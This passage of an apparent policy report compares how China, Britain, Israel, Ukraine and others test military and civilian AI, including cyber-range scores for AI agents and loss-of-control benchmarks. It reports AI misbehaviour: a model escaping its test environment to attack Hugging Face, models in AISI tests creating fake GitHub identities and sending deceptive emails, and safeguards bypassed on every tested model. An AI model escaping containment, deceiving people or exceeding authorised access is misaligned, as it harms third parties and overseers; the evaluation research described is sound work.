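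In the laboratory's cyber test, for example, an AI agent has to break into isolated test computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks fall into four groups: 17 have one vulnerable machine, seven have several machines (some of them usually secure), five require the agent to use one machine to reach the next, and three are behind up-to-date firewalls. The groups count for 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the overall score, respectively. The agent gets five attempts at each task and needs to succeed only once, which is a sensible rule for estimating what a patient attacker could do. The laboratory published scores for ten of the models.

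| Model | One machine | Several machines | Chained | Firewalled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
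| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Every model did worse when it faced several machines. Agents wasted effort on secure machines, so a good score against a single target that is certain to be vulnerable exaggerates what a model could do on a real network. No model completed the hardest chain of attacks.

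The results need some care because the laboratory's text and scores are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, yet their scores include one success each for three models. If the text is right, Claude's overall score falls to about 0.27, GPT-5.2's to 0.21 and MiniMax's to 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the important finding that some of these models could defeat a modern firewall no longer holds. Liu and colleagues also call Seed-OSS the weakest model, although two others scored lower. Parts of the text may date from an earlier round. An outside reviewer would probably have caught these inconsistencies.

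Other tests showed that training a model on data that was only 1% to 5% bad could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects, and that reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up from experience. In its first round, in 2025, the laboratory had found no model that crossed a "red line", its term for an unacceptable outcome, though some had crossed "yellow lines", which are early warnings.

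These scores are already old. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Triolo heard visitors in Shanghai discussing the incident. A laboratory that tests models after release will always be somewhat behind, which is a practical reason to give it access earlier.

### Measuring loss of control

Chinese researchers now work on loss of control even though no rule obliges developers to test for it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), from a group around the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi, tested 22 models on written scenarios. Most gave unsafe answers at a high rate on power-seeking and the loss of human agency. However, a model's answers about imaginary situations may not reliably predict what it would do with real tools.

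Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tsinghua University, tried to deal with that problem in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 models 29 tasks and calculated three scores from the results: how far a model pursues goals its users do not want, how capable it is of causing harm, and how well it evades monitoring. They multiplied the scores because a model must have all three traits to be dangerous. A model with 0.8 for capability, 0.8 for evasion and 0.1 for unwanted goals would score 0.064 overall. Raising its unwanted-goals score to 0.5 would bring the total to 0.32.

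They then ran 400 simulated cases in which a model had an opportunity to pursue a harmful goal. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and a second model, checking the record afterwards, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, though with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios. The team built the scenarios from the same components as the score, which probably helped the score predict the results. This is promising academic research, but nothing suggests that a Chinese regulator uses it to approve models.

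Concordia AI tracks the same risks over time on its own monitoring platform. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported that the highest risk index on record had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures describe the worst models rather than the typical one, because a record high can't fall. The risk indices of the GPT and Claude families had stayed low throughout. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

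Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is much more alarming than the earlier findings, but how alarming depends on whether the old and new models were given the same tests, because changes to the platform can also change the scores.

### Safety as compliance

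Graylin reports from the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already find burdensome, not as a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

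Several of Graylin's contacts blamed American restrictions on chip exports, saying that companies short of computing power will cut corners on testing. This is probably partly true, because thorough tests of large models are expensive. But the companies have a reason to say so, since they want the restrictions lifted, and they decide how much of their computing power goes to testing. Their admission that their safety work is mainly about compliance is more believable, because it doesn't improve their reputation with foreign visitors.

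Triolo was more impressed. He thought President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety in the opening speech were groundbreaking, and he saw a division of labour emerging in which Shanghai builds the tests and Beijing's institutes work out which risks to test for. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Triolo's and Graylin's accounts are compatible, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin companies. It is unclear whether the institutes' work will reach the companies.

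Z.AI, formerly known as Zhipu and a signatory of the voluntary Seoul commitments, is a partial exception. In November 2026 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers should set stricter limits before releasing such a model, because they cannot recall it, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The framework is voluntary, so its value depends on what Z.AI does with its next dangerous model. The one small sign of practice is a September report in Concordia AI's newsletter that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

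If Chinese laboratories do little more than the rules require, their safety practice depends heavily on the content of those rules. A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities might therefore change their behaviour faster than voluntary benchmarks would.

### What Chinese military experts worried about

None of this shows how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tests its systems. The best source on its experts' thinking, now mainly of historical interest, is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, concentrating on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, and defence industry staff wrote another 16.

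These experts shared many of the worries in the Pentagon's guidebook. They wrote that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that tests were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacked standards for them. Some feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a crisis. They were particularly concerned about data. Researchers at a naval academy complained that the military kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them. China had also not fought a war for over four decades, and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat, so a system could do well on exercise data and fail in battle.

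They also sensibly proposed standard test data for AI-guided missiles, dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment, and testing each component separately before the whole system. Chinese experts later helped add similar advice to the CNAS list.

Bresnick notes that many of the authors had no access to secret programmes, and those who did could not write about them. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also counted recommendations for improvement as evidence of a weakness. This is reasonable but may overstate the problem, since engineers everywhere recommend better tests. Censorship would lead the articles to understate it. The articles show that Chinese specialists understood the difficulties several years ago, but it is not known whether the PLA has since dealt with them.

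### What the army asked to buy

In a later CSET study of purchasing, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 public PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find those related to AI, then read many of them. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest, find submarines, recognise faces, produce and detect deepfakes, and identify targets on land, at sea and in space. Most of the projects were small, and none was for a major weapon.

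Tenders show what a buyer asked for, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the requests led to working products or whether the PLA adopted any. They had no information on how the systems performed in tests. The sample also leaves out classified purchases, which probably include the most dangerous systems.

Still, the requests contain a few clues about testing. Some were for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million, and one request for a deepfake detector included three benchmark datasets. At least some buyers therefore set measurable targets, which is the first step in testing. The camera target would be hard to verify, because showing that a rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million independent trials without an error. Testers could perhaps run that many by computer on stored footage, but not in a field exercise.

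The study does not describe who would check the results or whether soldiers would try the products first. This omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the researchers were looking for the capabilities the PLA wanted, not testing clauses.

The schedules are more informative. Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months. At ten realistic trials a day, showing a failure rate below 1% would take between a sixth and a third of that time, and showing one below 0.1% would take longer than the whole contract. But Probasco and colleagues think many of these projects are experiments, and GAO recommends quick prototyping to the Pentagon. It would be dangerous for the PLA to move a prototype into regular use without a longer test, but no public source shows whether it does this.

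According to the study, the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. This motive may matter more for safety than the PLA's timetable. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if officers can and will reject bad advice. An army that buys software because it doubts its officers' judgement has reason to encourage them to follow the software's advice, and the officers have reason to comply.

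### DeepSeek and the PLA

Some of the requests were for DeepSeek models. This is good evidence that parts of the PLA wanted them by the end of 2024, before the R1 model made the company famous. It does not show which units received a model, what they used it for or whether anyone tested it for that use.

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so the PLA could download a model and run it on a closed network without the company's cooperation or knowledge. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could hardly arise in the same form, because a company that has published its weights cannot withhold them from one customer. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals, and may weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data eroded a model's safeguards. If DeepSeek later fixed a fault, the PLA's copy would still have it until someone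 there installed the fix.

Open weights have an advantage for testing, though. PLA engineers could examine the model's internal workings, run it as often as they liked and freeze one version for a long trial, although they may not do so. The Pentagon can do only some of this with a closed commercial model.

Civilian tests of R1 suggest what military testers might find. CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they described as a new kind of content risk. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. Unlike a censor, a commander waiting for an answer would worry more about the second problem, which a system could have even if it passed a content test.

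### The statements of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

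This is a marked change of tone. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that, not long before, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The change began before November. Xi had spoken about safety in July, and by September the internet regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI in biology.

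An essay in Qiushi shows officials and companies which concerns the leadership considers legitimate, which can help researchers get funding and attention, but it creates no duties or powers. The planning agency's promise is more concrete, but its effect depends on a text that has not yet been published. "Life cycle" could mean tests before release, monitoring afterwards and a procedure for withdrawing a faulty model, or it could mean paperwork at each stage. Recent precedents are not very encouraging, since none of the 2025 governance framework, the emergency guidelines and the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law imposed binding duties on frontier risks.

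The first thing to look for is a revised plan from TC260's working group. The existing plan for AI safety standards dates from January 2025 and implements a framework that TC260 has since replaced twice. A new standard would probably change practice if it were compulsory, named specific dangerous capabilities and set a test result that models must not exceed. Someone would also need the power to examine models before release, which Shanghai AI Laboratory does not appear to have. The most convincing evidence of a change in practice would be a company delaying or changing an important model because it had failed such a test.

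CAICT could provide another indicator with less effort. Its benchmark already includes tests for deception and loss of control, so it could run them and publish the results with the models' names whenever its ministry wanted. Outsiders would learn little about the PLA from civilian standards unless those standards explicitly covered military systems or the PLA adopted them in its contracts.

### Comparing unequal records

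This evidence does not show whether the PLA tests its AI, or whether the Pentagon is more careless than the PLA. GAO looked for gaps in ten American projects and published what it found, but China has no published counterpart to those audits. Outsiders would see almost nothing of the PLA's testing whether it was done well or badly, so the lack of public information is very weak evidence either way.

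American openness has limits too. The Pentagon has not released recent error rates for Maven or a list of the autonomous weapons that passed its review. Some of the PLA's requests, meanwhile, are surprisingly frank about sensitive subjects, including operations against satellites, probably because it wanted bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry. The difference is that American auditors can demand internal records and publish unwelcome findings. Without published audits, foreign governments and most Chinese citizens have to take the safety of Chinese systems on trust, although the lack of audits does not prove that those systems are less safe.

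CSET's researchers could still learn more from the public PLA requests they collected. The requests are no longer online, but the researchers have the texts and could count those in which the PLA asked for an independent acceptance test, a trial with real users or a maximum error rate. The count would show only what the PLA asked for, not what it did, but it would replace some of the guesswork about whether its buyers consider testing at all.

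## How do other governments test and oversee the AI they build or field?

China publishes many test results for civilian AI models but almost nothing about how its army tests AI. Britain has published detailed rules for military AI but no test results, and much of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from Israeli soldiers speaking anonymously. The same four questions apply to each government: what must it test, who does the testing, who can stop a system from entering service, and what can outsiders see?

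### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI, so it appears to cover the language models that the Pentagon's testing manual leaves out. Project teams must test a system across the full range of conditions in which they plan to use it, including unusual cases, and show that it behaves safely outside that range. They must keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and a final check by a separate team. After an update, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new. They must set performance targets and meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk, though the directive gives no numbers.

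Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk, which is rated on a five-level scale. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister, approves "critical" projects. "Severe" and "major" projects go to a defence-wide body, such as the investment committee. The army, navy or other organisation running the project can approve the rest.

Officials base the rating on the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended", so a team could rate its project too low by trusting a human check that nobody has measured. If a targeting aid is wrong 5% of the time and its designers assume that officers catch nine errors in ten, the remaining error rate is 0.5%. If the officers really catch one in five, it is 4%, eight times as high, and the project may have needed more senior approval. The directive does, however, single out weapons for special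 attention.

The directive's rules on stopping are firmer than those in the international experts' list. The ministry must halt a project safely if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, and must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it. If a team cannot get enough assurance, it must not use AI. But the directive does not name an independent official who can order a halt, and none of the posts it creates resembles the Pentagon's operational test office.

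The UK Ministry of Defence's main new post is the Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, from the army to the body that runs the ministry's oil pipelines. Each organisation sends the ministry an annual statement that it is following the rules, backed by evidence that auditors could check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first statements, explains that these officers make sure others develop, test and certify systems, rather than doing so themselves. The reliability of their statements therefore depends on the evidence they receive.

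That summary calls the work "formative" and names a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem in every statement. This is fairly candid for a ministry reporting on itself, but the summary does not name any military AI systems or give test results, error rates or the number of projects halted. Its closing paragraph refers to "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not include them.

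### Does anyone check whether the British rules are followed?

Britain appears to have no counterpart to GAO's review of ten Pentagon projects. The harshest parliamentary verdict came before the directive, in December 2023, when the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee found that the government's "aspiration has not lived up to reality" (*Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*). A later report from the Commons Defence Committee dealt mostly with purchasing, data and skills. It found that AI experts had little influence on what the ministry bought, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS.

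Teams can also fall short of the directive without quite breaking it, because its cover note describes the text as "the aiming point or ideal end state" and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. That is reasonable for a new policy, but it makes the directive's "must" less binding than it looks. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the directive's requirements and describes practical difficulties in applying them.

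One small piece of outside evidence comes from Thomas (2026), *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, which used a freedom-of-information request to establish that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated text. Poor checking is much less dangerous in a policy paper than in targeting, but the ministry could not easily find out how often its staff miss errors in such text, because it keeps no central record of where they used AI.

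Ministers now want to move faster. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff from the defence secretary, the chief of the defence staff and three other senior officials, asks them to "be bold" and promises frontier models on networks of every classification as soon as possible. It also promises to explore, with the UK AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Mystic Depot, the Pentagon's planned test harness, has the same aim and limits.

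Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month route for awarding software and AI contracts. Large contracts previously took six and a half years on average to award. Testing need not be rushed to match, because it can take place after the contract is signed. But the ministry then needs a contractual right to the data, the model and repeated tests, and CSIS found that the directive's monitoring duties had not yet become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents and technical drawings, not for training data and model weights. The ministry's AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under attack, was still a pilot.

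Outsiders can see a little more of the UK Ministry of Defence's oversight process than of its results. The ministry publishes minutes of its ethics panel. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) records briefings by the army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on applying the rules. Ministers also name some systems when members of Parliament ask. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* reports one such answer, which listed ASGARD DECIDE, an army tool that combines intelligence, plans and target data. But the ministry's toolkit for rating ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards, so outsiders cannot check whether a tool like that was rated correctly.

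War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing, which the Ministry of Defence's rules already formally require. Britain lacks an outside body that can demand the test records and publish what it finds.

### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

Unlike Britain, Israel has published hardly any procedure, but there is extensive testimony about how it uses AI. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli army used in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of the north. The Gospel listed buildings to attack, and Lavender rated people by their suspected links to armed groups. The fourth, Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people's phones and raised an alert when they entered their homes, according to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik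 hale*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber.

The best-known figures come from *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, based on accounts from unnamed intelligence officers. The AI system it describes, also called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as possible targets. The officers knew it was wrong about one time in ten. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but could not verify them.

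The 10% error rate presumably applies to the names on the list, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 names. Applied to Gaza's roughly two million people, it would have meant about 200,000 mistakes, far more than the number of names on the list. TRT Haber, summarising a later +972 commentary, attributes the figure to the army's own internal check. If that check covered 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or 2,500 to 5,200 people. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers accepted an 80% probability. Both figures could be right, because accurate scores spread evenly between 80% and 100% would average 90%.

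Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these errors. The software selected people who resembled militants, so most of those wrongly listed were probably men too. Some had only a loose connection to an armed group, and nobody can establish that in 20 seconds.

Careful review of AI-generated targets was probably feasible, but not at the speed the government wanted. An intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation said that having a human review every target was "not feasible at all", but reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each name and finished in 37 days. Someone would still have had to check who else was in the building just before each strike.

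When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not struck 5,000, according to a newspaper report cited in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by day 35, about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in the 2014 war. AI may not have produced all of these targets. Ben Daniel argues that even an accurate system can lead to more deaths, because it lets an army attack far more often. A test that measures only errors per target would miss that effect.

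### The army's denial and the later inquiries

The Israeli army described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of operatives eligible for attack, in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. Overworked officers could still have ignored this rule, and a database becomes a target list in practice if nobody seriously questions its entries. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that reviews lasting under a minute would probably reflect too much trust in the machine, pressure to approve targets, and tired analysts.

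The army has not published how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected, figures that could settle much of this dispute.

More witnesses have come forward since. +972 Magazine's *NAZA* introduces a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is the army's term for expected civilian casualties. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) reports that the soldiers describe how the army routinely built civilian deaths into its targeting decisions. Accounts from 24 witnesses are much harder to dismiss than accounts from a few. But one of the film's two directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the original Lavender investigation, so the film does not independently confirm that investigation.

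Official inquiries have revealed little more about the software. In August 2026 the army said it had reviewed 150 incidents in Gaza and announced its first criminal investigations, according to the Associated Press's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026). Both concern troops who fired on vehicles, not strikes on targets that software had suggested. A UN commission and Amnesty International accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through its reported use of Lavender. Israel denies this. Researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak analysed Lavender and concluded that it breaks international humanitarian law, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). None of this work has produced a second measurement of the error rate, so the only one is still the 10% figure from anonymous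 sources.

According to TRT Haber's summary, the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after Lavender had flagged them. The broadcaster is openly hostile to Israel, and the claim needs better evidence. If it is true, the records would show an error rate of zero however often Lavender was wrong, and further use would not have exposed its mistakes.

### Ukraine's test range at the front

Ukraine also tests its systems largely by using them, but it gets much better feedback. Its soldiers were using Delta, a battle-management system that shows friendly and enemy forces on a shared map, before the government formally approved it in February 2023. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, began letting foreign manufacturers have their products tested at the front. A company sends its product and trains the users online, and Ukrainian units try it and report back.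 Units also earn points for strikes confirmed on video and can spend them on more drones, so they soon stop buying weapons that miss.

This cycle is fast because combat provides more trials than any test range can. Three days of combat at 1,000 similar missions a day provide as many trials as 300 days on a range that runs ten a day, and they take place against real jamming and camouflage.

But soldiers notice some failures much more often than others. A crew can see that a drone missed a tank, but if jamming cuts the video and the drone then picks the wrong vehicle, nobody may ever know. If drones attacked the wrong object in 1% of 1,000 daily missions, and units learned of one such case in ten, their reports would show one wrong attack a day instead of ten. Awarding points for confirmed hits gives units a reason to find and fix misses, but not to look for attacks on the wrong object.

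Ukraine has turned some of this experience into reusable test material. Its Avengers AI Labs hold daylight and thermal footage from drones, with over six million detections of objects such as tanks, infantry and Shahed attack drones. Engineers use this data to train and evaluate models. Britain became the first foreign partner with access under a deal signed in August 2026, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. The ministry then invited proposals from companies and will admit up to 12.

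Six million detections are valuable, but they include only the objects that observers recorded. If earlier observers spotted only 70% of hidden launchers, a model that finds 90% of the launchers in the records might find as few as 63% of all those present. Testers can correct for this by searching the raw footage for missed objects, but this is slow. The British announcement also mentions swarms that hunt submarines in the North Atlantic, and footage of tanks in Ukraine would be of very little use for testing them. Under JSP 936, data should be relevant to the planned conditions of use, so British companies will need other evidence for such a swarm.

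There is little public information on which tests a Ukrainian drone must pass before its first mission, or on who could withdraw it for endangering civilians. Ukraine's approach makes sense for a country under invasion that needs to hit tanks. The case for it is weaker for peacetime armies, which have time to test first, and weaker still for systems that choose which people to kill. The two wars suggest that testing by use works when a failure is visible to the user, has consequences for the user and is reported to an engineer. According to the officers, Lavender's errors met none of those conditions.

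### Russia

The public evidence on Russia is too thin to answer any of the four questions. According to War on the Rocks, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The attack suggests that Russia has fielded such a weapon, but it doesn't show how Russia tested it. The wreckage could look the same whether the drone misidentified its target or was sent to attack anything that moved. Ukrainian engineers who examine captured drones may learn what software the drones carry, but not which tests the software passed or who approved it.

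### What public money buys in civilian models

National language models carry lower stakes than weapons, and governments could attach safety conditions to the funding. South Korea has the most obvious opportunity, because its ministry could require a safety result at each stage of its national contest. The published weighting of benchmarks and assessments does not show how many points, if any, a team could lose for a dangerous model, though safety may well have counted in the assessments. A separate pass mark for safety would be better than points, since a very capable model could otherwise offset poor safety with high scores elsewhere.

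Switzerland relies on openness. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Its technical report describes how they filtered toxic and personal material out of the training data and used a training method that discourages the model from reciting texts word for word. They also published the training code, intermediate versions and evaluation tools, so an outside laboratory can repeat their tests or run harder ones. Few military programmes could be this open. But publishing the means to test a model does not show that it meets a safety standard, and it is not clear that Swiss funding depended on meeting one.

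The United Arab Emirates has also published the weights of its Falcon models. The information released with Falcon-40B in 2023 warned against using it in a product without adequately assessing the risks. This leaves safety testing of an unfinished model to whoever deploys it. A ministry that builds a service on an open model should budget for its own tests, even if another state paid for the training.

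### Where the cases agree

None of the four militaries in the table is publicly known to have an independent body that can stop an AI system on safety grounds, and none is known to have published an error rate for a system in service. Britain and Israel, like the United States, rely on human review without publishing how many errors the reviewers catch. These patterns are fairly solid, though secret arrangements may exist.

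Other conclusions would need more cases. Two wars are too few to show whether fighting generally weakens testing, particularly when Israel and Ukraine were trying to hit such different targets. Britain's rules are the most detailed of those covered here, but its AI has not been used in a campaign on the scale of Gaza, so nobody knows whether the rules would be followed in one. The three civilian models show that approaches differ, but they are too few to show which approach produces the safest model.

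| Case | What the state must test | Who tests | Who can stop it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Behaviour across planned conditions, and again after updates | Project teams, with a separate team for verification | Ministers, senior officials and the project's own managers | The directive and a yearly summary, but no results |
| Israel (targeting) | No published requirement | The army, reportedly | Commanders | Army statements and soldiers' testimony |
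| Ukraine | Unclear before first use | Front-line units and developers | Units can stop using a product; formal powers unclear | General descriptions; partners get some data |
| Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Incidents and captured equipment |
| South Korea (civilian) | Benchmarks, plus expert and user assessments | The ministry and its assessors | The ministry, by ending support | Weighting and some benchmark scores |
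| Switzerland (civilian) | No known safety pass mark | The developers, and anyone who downloads the model | The developers, but only before release | Model, code and evaluation tools |
| United Arab Emirates (civilian) | No known safety pass mark | The state laboratory, then whoever deploys the model | The laboratory, but only before release | Model weights and usage warnings |

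## Do government evaluation institutes and shared standards bind developers?

Several governments also have evaluation institutes, which test advanced models, mostly from private companies. The best documented is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so it is a research body and not a regulator. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it has no known power to require access or delay a release.

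### What AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next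 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test therefore showed that the model could take over such a network, but ten attempts were too few to establish how often it would. The range also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which somebody had already gained access. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with that equipment.

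AISI published all of this, including the limits. Its influence depends on such publications and on private advice to developers. It also relies on those developers for access, which may give it a reason to be tactful. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British government's DSIT, states that AISI's regular report on AI trends is not meant to make policy recommendations.

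### The December cyber range

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with encrypted internal traffic and automated protection against intruders, and nobody planted a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, and AISI expected no public model to finish the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

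Two OpenAI models finished it within the year. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
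| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above 78% under the conditions of the test. Those conditions were easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in a router's set-up let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without login credentials. AISI's own review missed the mistake, and more runs would not have corrected for it, because it affected all of them. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no human defenders.

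The models ran without their safeguards, so the result measures what they can do for someone who has already bypassed those safeguards. A decision about release also requires evidence of how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which AISI tests too. Its testers found a general way around one model's safety rules in minutes, but needed several hours for a model of the next generation. They found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

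AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. Customers could use the model for about two weeks before the findings were public. OpenAI had already given the model the highest cyber-risk rating on its own scale, so the findings probably did not surprise the company. Nothing suggests that AISI asked OpenAI to delay the release, and OpenAI could have refused if it had.

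Testing dangerous models also creates risks. In July 2026, models in AISI's cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key cyber filters. It disclosed the incident itself and later ran Zero Energy with the internet off. But an institute that runs such models is itself a government user of AI, and someone outside the institute should check its precautions.

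### The American centre and the classified tests

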